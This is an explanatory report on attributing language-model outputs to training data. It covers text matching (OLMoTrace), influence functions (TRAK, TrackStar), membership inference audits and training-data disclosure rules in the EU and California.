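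5. **Rank the documents.** The keyword formula BM25 scores each document against the prompt and response together.

The first step is the slowest, and a suffix array makes it practical. Suppose the response is "the keeper lit the lamp at dusk" and the training data are "the lamp went out and the keeper lit the lamp". A search for the whole response finds no match, but it ends where the response would belong in the array's alphabetical list, between "the keeper lit the lamp" and "the lamp". The longest match must come from one of these two entries, so the program compares both with the response and finds a match of five words. It therefore needs only one search for each starting token.

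In a test on 98 conversations, with responses averaging 458 tokens, the system took about 4.5 seconds to find the matches and fetch the documents. GPT-4o judged the top-ranked document relevant in 63% of the conversations. That figure may be slightly too high, because Liu and colleagues had used GPT-4o's ratings to tune the system.

### When matching words mislead

The software developer Simon Willison (2025) tried OLMoTrace on Olmo 3 and reported the results in *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*. The model wrote a biography that wrongly described him as a co-founder of the AI company Cohere and an employee of Anthropic. None of the documents OLMoTrace found were related to him. One was a page about someone else that matched the phrase "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in".

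The second step may partly explain this. If each token in an eight-token stock phrase makes up a thousandth of the corpus, the product of their frequencies is 10⁻²⁴. For a three-token name whose tokens each make up a millionth of the corpus, the product is 10⁻¹⁸, so the program would keep the stock phrase ahead of the name. A false claim is also less likely than a stock phrase to appear word for word in the training data.

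A relevant match can also mislead. According to the news site GeekWire, Ai2's researchers looked up the sum 36 + 59, which Anthropic had used to study how its model Claude does arithmetic. They found the sum and its answer, 95, several times in their training data and suggested that a model might be repeating it. But a model that can add would also answer 95. A better test would compare a model's accuracy on sums that appear in the corpus with its accuracy on equally hard sums that don't. Claude's training data may also differ from Ai2's.

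Exact matching also misses text that a model has adapted. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether OLMoTrace can find the original code after some of the repeated names in a fragment are replaced with random strings. The fragments were cut from 100,000 pieces of code. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which is the average score over all searches, as a percentage. A search scores 1 if the right document comes first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third and so on.

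| Length of fragment | OLMoTrace | HybridSourceTracker |
|---|---|---|
| 7 tokens | 26.1 | 10.5 |
| 15 tokens | 31.4 | 35.0 |
| 30 tokens | 39.2 | 68.9 |
| 60 tokens | 44.3 | 89.6 |
| 120 tokens | 53.4 | 95.4 |
| 480 tokens | 67.3 | 99.3 |

HybridSourceTracker, the researchers' own system, uses a neural network to find 100 pieces of code similar to the fragment, then ranks them by how many short runs of characters they share with it. Renaming a variable changes only the short runs that contain it. In OLMoTrace, each renamed variable cuts a long match in two, and the remaining pieces may be common to many files.

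The true gap is probably a little smaller, because HybridSourceTracker's scores come from a test that altered only half the fragments. The test also used edited code from real files, and a language model may adapt code in other ways.

Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the matching documents as causes of the output or as evidence for it, but the documents can still help users check a claim. For example, when a model states that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, OLMoTrace finds pages with the same words and often links to the original website, where the user can judge the source.

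### Influence as a change to the training data

To find out whether a document affected an answer, a researcher can retrain the model without that document and compare the results. Nadkarni and colleagues' method of editing documents and retraining from a checkpoint takes less compute, but nobody could repeat it for each of billions of documents. Influence functions, which come from statistics, estimate the effect from the already trained model.

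They estimate what would happen if training gave one document slightly more weight. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, give the standard formula, which for a language model can be written as

influence = ∇L(answer)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(document)

L is the loss, which is low when the model gives a text high probability. The formula has three factors:

- **∇L(document)** is the gradient of the loss on the document. It has one number for each parameter, which records how much the loss would change if that parameter increased slightly. Training on the document moves the parameters in the opposite direction.
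- **∇L(answer)** is the same list for the answer under investigation. If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on the document also makes the answer more probable.
- **H⁻¹** is the inverse of the Hessian, a grid that records how sharply the loss on the whole training set curves as the parameters change. Where it curves steeply, the other documents hold the parameters in place, so the inverse reduces the document's estimated effect.

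The symbol ᵀ means that, after the correction for curvature, we multiply the matching numbers in the two lists and add up the products. If the result is positive, giving the document more weight would make the answer more probable.

A toy model shows how this works. Its only parameter, θ, is its estimate of how many years after 1880 the Tarn Skerry lighthouse opened. Page A gives the correct year, 1884, and page B wrongly gives 1880. The loss on each page is half the squared error, and training minimizes the average of the two losses, which gives θ = 2, or the year 1882. The table shows each page's influence on the answer "1884".

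| | Page A (1884) | Page B (1880) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient for the answer | −2 | −2 |
| Gradient for the page | −2 | 2 |
| Curvature, H | 1 | 1 |
| Influence | 4 | −4 |
| Estimated change in the answer's loss if the page is removed | +2 | −2 |
| Actual change | +6 | −2 |

Each page has half the weight in training, so the estimated effect of removing a page is half its influence, with the sign reversed. The signs are right, but the estimate for page A is far too small, because this kind of estimate is meant for slight changes and removing the page removes half the training data.

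With 50 copies of each page, the formula is much more accurate for a single copy. It estimates that removing one copy of page A raises the loss by 0.040, and the actual increase is 0.041. But the estimates for all 50 copies add up to 2, while removing them all raises the loss by 6. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) argues that in real models, too, the scores of individual documents don't add up to the effect of a group, and an estimate for reweighting a document doesn't automatically apply to removing it.

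Curvature made no difference in this example because H was 1. Suppose a model has two parameters, one for lighthouse dates and one for general writing style, and the answer's gradient is (1, 1). A short page that gives the date has the gradient (1, 0), and a long, irrelevant page has (0, 3). Without the curvature correction, the relevant page scores 1 and the irrelevant page scores 3. If the loss has a curvature of 1 for dates and 10 for style, dividing by the curvature leaves the relevant page's score at 1 and reduces the irrelevant page's score to 0.3.

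The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the loss around it is shaped like a simple bowl. Neither assumption holds well for large neural networks. Park and colleagues note that influence functions are accurate for linear models but can perform poorly for deep networks.

### Making the calculation affordable

For a model with 8 billion parameters, each gradient has 8 billion numbers and the Hessian has 64 billion billion. Researchers therefore need to compress the gradients and approximate the curvature.

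Researchers compress a gradient into a much shorter list by multiplying it by a fixed set of random numbers, a method called random projection. Dot products of the short lists are close to those of the full gradients, so researchers can compute each document's short list once and reuse it for every question.

To estimate curvature, they replace second derivatives with averages of products of gradients, which are easier to compute. They may also ignore interactions between distant parts of the network.

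Park and colleagues combine random projection with another simplification in TRAK. They treat a network near its final parameters as a much simpler model, for which statisticians have a good formula for the effect of removing an example. They then average the scores over a few trained models.

"TRAK: Attributing Model Behavior at Scale" tests scores that estimate how much each training example influenced a model's output. The test trains models on random subsets of the data and checks whether the total score of the examples in each subset predicts the model's output. On an image classifier and a small language model, TRAK did as well as a method that requires training thousands of models, and was 100 to 1,000 times faster.

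That success did not carry over to a much larger search. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, used TRAK to look for sentences that state a given fact. TRAK's MRR was 0.401 when the candidates included 300 irrelevant sentences per fact, but fell to 0.001 when it searched all 19.6 million sentences in the dataset.

Their own method, TrackStar, divides each number in a gradient by its typical size, so that a few unusually active parameters don't dominate, and then uses random projection to reduce the gradient to 65,536 numbers. Its curvature correction gives less weight to features shared by all the test questions, such as the phrase "is located in the following country". Finally, it scales every gradient to the same length, because long documents tend to have large gradients whatever they are about.

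### TrackStar against text search

Chang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the English part of C4, which has 365 million passages and 160 billion tokens. TrackStar's index of these passages takes up 87 terabytes. An infini-gram index of the same text, at seven bytes per token, would take up about one terabyte.

For 5,415 facts, they retrieved passages with TrackStar, with BM25 and with the embedding model Gecko. They used a language model to judge whether each passage stated the fact. To measure a passage's effect, they trained the finished model for one more step on that passage alone and recorded the change in the probability of the right answer. The last column of the table shows the average change for the top ten passages.

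| Method | MRR for passages that state the fact | Facts with such a passage in the top ten | Change in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| Gecko | 0.636 | 82.6% | +0.54% |
| Gradients, without scaling to equal length | 0.003 | 1.5% | +0.04% |
| Gradients, scaled to equal length | 0.252 | 39.3% | +1.95% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | +2.11% |

TrackStar did better than the simpler gradient methods on every measure. BM25 was much better at finding passages that state the fact, but TrackStar's passages had about 2.5 times as much effect on the model.

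BM25 choosing the wrong passages was not the only reason for this. In an earlier test on Wikipedia sentences, training on sentences known to state the fact raised the answer's probability by 0.52%, compared with 0.90% for the sentences TrackStar chose.

However, the measure of effect favors gradient methods, because the change produced by one small training step depends largely on how well the two gradients line up, which is close to what TrackStar calculates. The extra step also measures what the finished model can still learn from a passage, so a page from which it learned the fact early in training may show little effect.

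### Influential passages that don't state the fact

Chang and colleagues examined TrackStar's top ten passages for each fact. For facts whose two names appear together in 100 to 1,000 C4 passages, almost 40% of the top ten stated the fact, and another 40% at least partly matched one of the names.

Some of these partial matches suggest that the model was guessing from familiar patterns. The model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, but the top passage was about a professor in California also named Alemayehu. The model may have associated the first name with Ethiopia and guessed the capital. For a question about the country of the Munich Symphony Orchestra, the top passage was a listing for a recording by the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra.

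Other passages support the answer only by inference. For a question about a Dutch writer's native language, TrackStar retrieved a page that gives his birthplace as Amsterdam. Some results are irrelevant. For a question about the city where Cadillac was founded, the top passage was an advertisement for a comics podcast.

Passages that state the fact were also less common for the most frequent facts. One likely reason is that the model learned these facts early, so the passages that state them had very small gradients by the end of training.

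Tracing answers marked wrong can also expose mistakes in the test. Chang and colleagues traced 1,592 such answers and found a supporting passage for 28.5% of them. Many of these answers were correct alternatives. For example, the model called Ricky Gervais an actor, but the answer key accepted only "comedian".

The results of the two kinds of search became more alike as models grew and trained for longer, because more of TrackStar's top passages then stated the fact. Text search is still the better starting point for an auditor who wants a page that supports an answer. An influence method is more useful when the model seems to answer without any supporting page, because it may find the pages that led to a guess.

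### Testing the methods on invented facts

With real facts, nobody knows for certain which documents taught the model. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* by fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on invented facts. The documents for one task describe new computer functions that always return the same value, and those for the other give made-up rules for sorting objects into queues. The test questions use wording that never appears in the training documents.

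Each fact had between 1 and 50 documents, and the researchers counted how many of them a method ranked at the top. For the functions, TRAK found about 90% of the documents when each fact had one and less than 10% when each had 50. EK-FAC, which approximates curvature layer by layer, fell from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents that imitated the questions' format reduced TRAK's score to almost zero. BM25 did well throughout, mainly because each function had a unique name.

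Some of this decline may be correct. If 50 documents state a fact, removing one may hardly change the answer, so an accurate estimate of that document's effect would be close to zero.

Yu and colleagues found two other causes. First, only a few words in a document state the fact, and averaging over the whole document dilutes their scores. Second, the usual loss gives these words too little weight once the model has learned them. If the model gives a token probability p, its gradient under the usual loss is

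∇(−log p) = (1 − p) × ∇(−log(p / (1 − p)))

When p is 0.99, the factor 1 − p is 0.01, so a token the model predicts confidently contributes very little. Yu and colleagues therefore dropped the factor, used only the second gradient in the formula, and averaged only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens. In one test with 50 documents per fact and added distractors, these two changes raised the share that a simple gradient method found from 1% to 100%.

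They then tried the new loss on an older benchmark of real facts, removing the top-ranked documents and retraining the model. Removing the documents lowered accuracy by 8% with TRAK's original scores and by 40% with the new loss. For EK-FAC, both changes together increased the drop from 30% to 46%. These results are stronger evidence than a better ranking because removing the documents changed what the model could answer. But all these tests used fine-tuning, which involves far fewer documents and much shorter training than pretraining, and the invented facts had one-token answers.

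### Errors along the training run

Some methods use the whole training run, not just the final model, to estimate how leaving a document out of one update would change every later update. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) checked such estimates by leaving examples out and rerunning the rest of training.

The largest avoidable error came from assuming the wrong optimizer. Most of these methods assume plain gradient descent (SGD), in which each update is proportional to the current gradient. Developers usually train language models with AdamW, which also uses earlier gradients and rescales the update for each parameter. Deng and colleagues derived a version of the estimate for AdamW. The table gives the rank correlation between estimated and actual effects.

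| Model and training | Learning rate | Estimate assuming SGD | Estimate for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, further pretraining | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, further pretraining | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuning | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuning | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The formula treats every update as a small, straight step, so its errors grow with the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. These errors accumulate over the rest of training, so estimates should be least reliable for documents from early pretraining, because many large updates follow them.

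*DebugLM* (2026) raises a related concern that the estimates become unstable when a model goes through several stages of training with different data and goals. It instead trains the model to report where its knowledge came from, but this can't help an auditor whose model wasn't trained that way. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) works on finished models and avoids computing a gradient for every document. It adjusts the model in two opposite directions and looks for training texts whose loss differs between the two versions. Its rankings of training texts agreed well with the effects measured by retraining models from scratch.

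### Do the methods agree?

Because computing gradients takes a lot of computation, an auditor may be tempted to substitute a method that needs less. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) tested this substitution with 12 methods on seven models, including Olmo 3 7B, fine-tuned on five datasets. The methods used gradients, the model's internal activations, shared words or embeddings from other models.

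One test measured how well the scores from one method predicted which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods used the same kind of information. When they used different kinds, it exceeded 65% only if one method used shared words and the other used embeddings.

BM25 is therefore a poor substitute for a gradient method. Using it to choose which passages a gradient method ranks is also risky, because it could drop influential passages that share few words with the question. The study doesn't show which methods are right, because it compared them with one another and not with the results of retraining. It also ranked 1,000 random documents at a time, most of which probably had little to do with the question, so some of the disagreement may be about documents that hardly matter.

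### From answers to abilities

Researchers can also apply influence functions to part of a network. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) traced the origins of induction heads, components that help a model continue a repeated pattern. If a text contains "Tarn Skerry" and later "Tarn", an induction head makes "Skerry" more likely to come next. The researchers replaced the loss on an answer with a score for how well the head does this, and they considered only that head's parameters.

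In Pythia models with 14 million to 160 million parameters, the most influential texts were often highly repetitive, such as LaTeX and XML code. Removing these texts, which made up at most 10% of the data in the period studied, made induction heads appear later, and repeating them made the heads appear sooner. Removing or repeating random texts had no such effect.

The heads eventually reached similar strength either way, so the selected texts affected when the heads formed more than whether they did. Chen and colleagues also traced components of OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, but did not retrain the models to check the results.

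Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes a study of where Olmo 3's social reasoning comes from. The researchers, led by Glenn Matlin and Chandreyi Chakraborty, sampled 5.68 million of the 1.26 billion documents in Dolma 3, covering 576 categories. They estimated each document's influence on four benchmarks and combined the results by category. Answers on SocialIQA, a test of everyday social situations, depended unusually heavily on literature, customer support and other writing about people. The benchmarks on science and general knowledge depended more on explanatory text.

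Matlin and colleagues then used a technique called unlearning to make the model forget the most influential literary documents. Its SocialIQA score fell further than when it unlearned random documents from the same category. This supports the influence estimates, but unlearning is a weaker test than retraining. The researchers warn that suppressed behavior can return and that unlearning can damage related knowledge.

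The sample covered less than 0.5% of the documents. That may be enough to compare broad categories, but it would probably miss the one page that gives a lighthouse's opening date.

Matlin and colleagues argue that researchers should judge attribution by whether it improves decisions about pretraining data. Researchers would use it to identify a useful property of documents, select new text with that property and train a model on it. They would then compare the result with those from less compute-intensive ways of choosing text, such as quality classifiers. Each approach would use the same total amount of computing, including any used for attribution.

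One case they discuss shows why a list of influential documents may not be enough. An earlier study traced toxic output in a small Pythia model, but removing the 10% of documents with the highest influence scores reduced toxicity by at most 10%. The scores mixed toxic passages with common function words and isolated odd tokens. After separating the toxic passages from the rest, the researchers discouraged the model from learning them and cut toxicity by a factor of four to ten.

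The proposed comparison would be a good test for developers but is less suitable for auditors. A method could correctly identify the documents behind an answer and still work poorly for choosing new training documents, because the model may already have learned what it can from similar ones.

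## What can be audited when the training data are closed

Most people use models whose training data only the developer can search. An auditor can still ask such a model about a fact in several wordings and in both directions. If the weights are public, the auditor can also train probes on the activations. Four other audit steps require the corpus and have only imperfect substitutes.

| Step that needs the corpus | Substitute | Main source of error |
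|---|---|---|
| Counting how often a fact appeared | Counts from an open corpus, or Wikipedia page views | The closed corpus may differ, especially for rare names |
| Labeling a fact absent | Dates, or searches of several open corpora | The developer may have used text that no open corpus contains |
| Finding leaked test questions | Membership inference, which guesses from a model's outputs whether it trained on a text | The signal is weak, and predictable text can look like training text |
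| Tracing an answer to documents | A similar model trained on open data | The results describe the other model |

Closed training data hinder attribution more than any other kind of audit. In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) estimated the influence of training examples without access to the trained model, by training a substitute on the same data and calculating influence on the substitute. This worked fairly well if the substitute had the same general architecture, even at a different size, and failed if the architecture was wrong. An outsider can often guess the architecture, since most language models are transformers. But the method also requires the full training set, because it scores the examples in that set.

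### Borrowed corpora and popularity measures

Large web corpora overlap, which is probably why counts from OLMo 2's corpus helped QuCo-RAG decide when GPT-4.1 should look something up. If an auditor finds a page in several open corpora, a closed model trained on web text has probably processed it too. Not finding the page is weaker evidence that the model hasn't processed it, because developers also use licensed text, books and conversations with users.

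In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) relied on this weaker kind of evidence. They asked GPT-4o, Qwen, OLMo and Llama to follow the rules of invented languages, such as one built from letter pairs that are rare in English. A model might succeed by recalling similar rules and answers from its training data, so they searched eight open corpora, including OLMo's, for 19 strings from their prompts and answers. Only one string appeared, between one and four times in some of the corpora, apparently in unrelated contexts.

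They also used infini-gram to check whether word sequences in the corpora would predict the right answers to 12 versions of their translation prompts. Only one shortened version led to a correct next token.

Zimmerman and colleagues acknowledge that these checks can't rule out exposure. How much a failed search lowers the chance of exposure depends on how far the corpora overlap. For example, an auditor might start with a 10% chance that a closed corpus contains a certain kind of text. If 70% of such texts would also be in one of the open corpora, finding no match lowers the chance to about 3%. If only 20% would be, it lowers the chance to about 8%. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the overlap for GPT-4o. An auditor can learn more from a failed search for OLMo, because its own corpus can be searched, although an exact search would still miss a paraphrase.

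Wikipedia page views are easier to obtain than training-data counts, but they correlate poorly with exposure among rare entities. An auditor with an open-weight model could instead estimate counts from the model's activations, as Merullo and colleagues did, but a single estimate can be wrong by a factor of several hundred.

### Why membership inference is weak

The simplest form of membership inference measures perplexity, on the assumption that a model assigns higher probability to text it trained on. A variant called Min-K% averages over only the least predictable tokens, such as the lowest 20%, because an unusual name tends to get a very low probability in text the model didn't train on. Another variant compares the model's probabilities with how much a compression program can shrink the text, which partly corrects for repetitive writing.

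These methods work poorly for single documents from pretraining. *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons: models train on most documents only about once, and the line between members and non-members is blurred. For example, if the corpus contains a slightly different copy of a page, the page is not a member, but the model has trained on nearly all its words. In the Hubble experiments, inserting a single copy of a text had almost no detectable effect on its probability, which supports the first reason.

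When texts that were in the training data (members) and texts that were not (non-members) come from the same source and period, most methods for telling them apart do no better than guessing. Some early studies reported much better results, which Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models*, attribute to differences between the texts compared. A common design treated texts from before a model's cutoff date as members and later texts as non-members. A program that looked only for recent names and dates could separate the two groups without using the model.

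To test whether a developer trained a closed model on a newspaper's archive, an auditor needs similar articles that the model did not train on, published in the same years. Such articles are hard to identify because any article published online in those years could have been in the training data.

### Natural identifiers

Rossi and colleagues get around this problem by generating the non-members. Web pages and code contain many random strings in a fixed format, such as shortened links, cryptocurrency addresses and hashes (strings of letters and digits that identify a file). They call these natural identifiers. Anyone who knows the format can generate more of them, and the new strings are almost certainly not in any training data.

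One audit used 127 false identifiers for each real identifier in a dataset. It calculated several membership scores for every string, trained a classifier to combine the scores, and ranked each real string among its 127 imitations. If the model never trained on the dataset, the real strings should be spread evenly through the ranks. A statistical test then checked whether the ranks were too uneven to be due to chance.

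With 100 identifiers per dataset, the test detected all eight tested parts of the Pile in each of three Pythia models, and all seven parts of Dolma in OLMo 7B. It raised no false alarms in seven control tests on data the models had not trained on, but seven is a small number, since a test with a 25% false alarm rate would still pass all seven 13% of the time. The design is a better reason to trust the method. Real and generated identifiers are equally random, so only training should make a model respond to them differently. This holds only if the generated strings match the format of the real ones exactly, and errors as small as the wrong capitalization produced false alarms.

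The result for Pythia 12B on the question-and-answer site StackExchange needs another control. No individual score separated real identifiers from generated ones with an AUROC above 0.51, and the scores were slightly better on StackExchange data that the model had not trained on. Yet the combined test found that the ranks were uneven, with a p-value of 0.0001. The main results include control tests for GitHub and the Pile as a whole, but not for StackExchange.

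Rossi and colleagues also adapted the idea to GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, by changing the numbers in each problem. After fine-tuning a model on 100 original problems, they could detect that it had trained on them. Auditors could use this method to look for leaked test questions. But because people chose the original numbers, a model might assign a higher probability to 48 paper clips than to 53 without having trained on the problem. The method therefore needs a check on a model that never trained on the problems.

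The tests covered only open models, because nobody could confirm the answer for a closed one. The method also needs token probabilities, and its result applies to a whole dataset. It might detect that a developer had used a website with many shortened links, but a single local-history page about Tarn Skerry would probably contain no identifiers.

### From a collection to a list of documents

A publisher may want to know which of its documents a developer used. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) presents a method that tests a collection as a whole and also lists suspected documents.

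For scientific papers, they divided each paper into eight passages of 1,024 tokens and combined several membership scores for each passage. They then gave most weight to the passages with the strongest evidence, because a model may have memorized only part of a paper. Finally, they compared each paper's score with those of papers known to be outside the training data:

p = (1 + non-members with a score at least as high) / (1 + all non-members)

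A small p means that few non-members look as much like training text.

A test of the method on Pythia 6.9B used papers from the Pile's training data (members) and its held-out sections (non-members). The AUROC for single papers was 0.76, compared with 0.53 for perplexity. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of non-members, the method caught 15.6% of members. The probability that a flagged paper is a member also depends on the share of members among the papers tested. At this threshold, it is about 94% if half the papers are members and about 14% if one in a hundred is.

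Membership in the training data was easier to detect for collections than for individual papers. When half the papers in a collection were members, the method detected membership in about 75% of collections of 30 papers and in all collections of 100. When the expected share of false identifications was kept below 10%, it identified fewer than 10% of the individual members, and only 11% to 13% even when every paper was a member.

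The method did much better on fine-tuning data. After a model had made two training passes over a set of medical questions and answers, the method could identify more than 90% of the records used in training when they made up most of the collection being tested. Niu and colleagues suggest that repeated exposure made the records easier to identify. Recent exposure may also have helped, since the Hubble results showed that texts were easier to detect if the model had trained on them recently.

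Applying the method to a closed model would be hard because it needs token probabilities and some documents whose membership is already known, which the developer might have to supply. Naming just one paper out of 100 at the 10% error rate requires a p of 0.001 or less, and therefore at least 999 known non-members. Niu and colleagues propose using texts published after the model's release, but this would bring back the difference in dates that misled earlier studies.

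### An audit without probabilities

Many commercial interfaces return text but few or no probabilities. Lau and colleagues designed their test, also published in November, for these interfaces. They give a model the beginning of a document and record whether it produces the correct next token. Then they repeat the request, adding excerpts from three similar documents in the same dataset before the text. The excerpts tend to help if the text is new to the model, because they supply vocabulary and style. They are more likely to interfere if the model has memorized the text and often predicted the token correctly without them.

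The score is the share of changed predictions that changed for the worse. For one patent from the Pile, the excerpts corrected 2 of a small Pythia model's predictions and made 11 wrong, a score of 11/13, or 85%. For a patent from 2025, they corrected 10 and made 1 wrong, a score of 9%. Only about one prediction in ten changes, so the audit tests 16 tokens per document, chosen from those that also occur in the excerpts. An audit of 100 documents takes at most 3,200 requests.

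On 11 open base models with up to 14 billion parameters, the test separated datasets the models had trained on from later datasets with an average AUROC of 0.95. The best of three earlier methods that also use only text reached 0.73.

The comparison may make the test look better than it is, because every unseen dataset was newer than the training data and some contained a different kind of text. For example, one comparison was between StackExchange posts and competition mathematics. A prediction can become wrong only if it was right at first, so text that is easy to predict may score high whether or not the model trained on it.

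The Pile's held-out sections would allow a fairer comparison, but Lau and colleagues rejected this kind of control because the training and held-out sections share so many phrases. They say their score measures a dataset's similarity to the training data, which makes it weak evidence that a developer used a particular dataset.

The test was then tried on five leading models with undisclosed training data. It was unreliable for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which mostly replied as assistants instead of continuing the document and produced the expected token only about 1% of the time. For Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models, texts that the developers had very likely used in training scored close to texts from 2026.

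MMLU scored no higher than the 2026 texts in any of the five models. Xu and colleagues found many MMLU questions in open corpora, so the low scores more likely reflect a failure of the test than clean training data. Lau and colleagues explain that strong models already predict familiar text so well that the excerpts change few predictions. The test also requires the user to write the beginning of the model's reply, which some developers no longer allow in newer models.

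### What developers disclose

Because these tests are so weak, outsiders depend largely on what developers choose to publish, and most publish little. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score was about 40, down from 58 in 2024. Training data was among the least transparent areas, and no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions.

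Part of the drop comes from a change in scoring, because Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) replaced some indicators and made others stricter. But companies also cooperated less. Only 30% of those contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% the year before.

Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta released their models' weights, yet their average score was 30. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. This finding applies to the best-known releases but not to every release, since the review also praises a Swiss public model, evidently Apertus, that was released with its data.

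### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the minimum content of that summary. The summary must include an overview of the data and a list of the main collections, according to *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers*, a notice from Malta's data protection authority (IDPC).

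Regulators gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for these models on August 2, 2026. They can request documents, evaluate models and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) in the law firm newsletter WSGR Data Advisor.

Since January 1, 2026, California's AB 2013 has required a high-level summary of the training data for AI systems released since the start of 2022. It does not require a searchable list of works. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the law's 12 topics, which include the datasets' sources or owners, the number of data points, the collection dates and the use of synthetic data. OpenAI's disclosure groups its data into broad categories, such as public material, partner data and user information, and gives about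 2018 as the start of collection.

xAI is challenging the law in court, arguing that it violates the company's freedom of speech. In March, a federal judge refused to block enforcement against xAI while the case continues. An appeals court heard xAI's appeal on November 18 but had published no decision by November 28, so the law remains in force. Legal experts told Transformer that a ruling for xAI could undermine similar requirements elsewhere (*The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*).

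Neither law would let anyone check whether the training data contained a particular fact. A summary might state that a developer had collected public web pages, but not whether they included the page that dates the Tarn Skerry lighthouse. An auditor could still use the list of main collections to choose the closest open corpus as a stand-in, and the date when data collection ended to show that a recent event came too late to be included.

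### Reasons for withholding data, and a partial remedy

xAI has argued in court that California's training data disclosure law "hands competitors a roadmap" for developing models (Law360, *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*). The judge accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found that xAI had not identified a specific one (PPC Land, *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*).

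Copyright is another likely reason developers keep training data closed. A searchable corpus would show authors which of their works a developer had copied, and copyright claims can be expensive. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic settled one case for $1.5 billion. Privacy is also a legitimate objection to publishing everything, since training data can include conversations with users and personal details from the web.

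A developer could address some of these concerns by keeping the corpus private and answering queries about it. An auditor would submit "Tarn Skerry" and "1884" and receive only the number of documents that contain both. Infini-gram already provides counts for open corpora.

Exact counts from a closed corpus can reveal its text. Someone who knows the first few words of a passage could try possible next words, keep one with a count above zero, and repeat until they had reconstructed the whole passage. Limiting queries would slow this down. Hiding counts below ten would offer more protection, but it would also hide the counts for rare facts, which an audit needs most. Counts also could not show whether a page states a fact, so someone with access to the text would have to read the matching pages.

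Outsiders would also have to trust that the index was complete. They could check this in part by prompting the model to recite long, distinctive passages and then searching the index for them. If a recited passage was not there, the index would probably be missing some of the training data.

### From open models to larger closed ones

Researchers can also study open models and assume that closed ones behave similarly. This assumption is safest for broad patterns that hold across many models. For example, models of very different sizes recall common facts better than rare ones, and larger models tend to know more of the rare ones. Closed models probably follow the same patterns.

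Specific numbers are much less likely to carry over to closed models. Merullo and colleagues found that relations became almost linear at a lower co-occurrence count in OLMo 7B than in OLMo 1B, but extending that trend to a model hundreds of times larger would be little better than a guess. In the Hubble experiments, the larger model needed fewer copies to memorize a passage, but training on more text weakened memorization. A leading closed model probably has both more parameters and more training text, and an auditor who knows neither figure can't tell which effect is stronger.

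Post-training adds further uncertainty. A closed model may have gone through far more reinforcement learning than Olmo 3, or trained on many reworded versions of a document that appears once on the web. Some products also search the web before they answer, so a correct answer may not come from training. Audit methods can also transfer badly between models. The method used by Lau and colleagues worked well on small open models but gave no clear result on any of the five leading ones.

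Few groups supply the models for this research. The fully open releases of 2026 include Ai2's Olmo Hybrid and Olmicro, a new version of Apertus, and K2-Horizon. Many of the studies that compare a model's answers with its own corpus use Ai2's models, so a peculiarity of Ai2's data or training could be mistaken for a general property of language models. Repeating the main experiments on Apertus would be a good check, because a different team trained it on different data, and its 70-billion-parameter version is more than twice the size of the largest Olmo model. Apertus was trained to suppress word-for-word recall, so it would suit tests of factual knowledge better than tests of memorized text.
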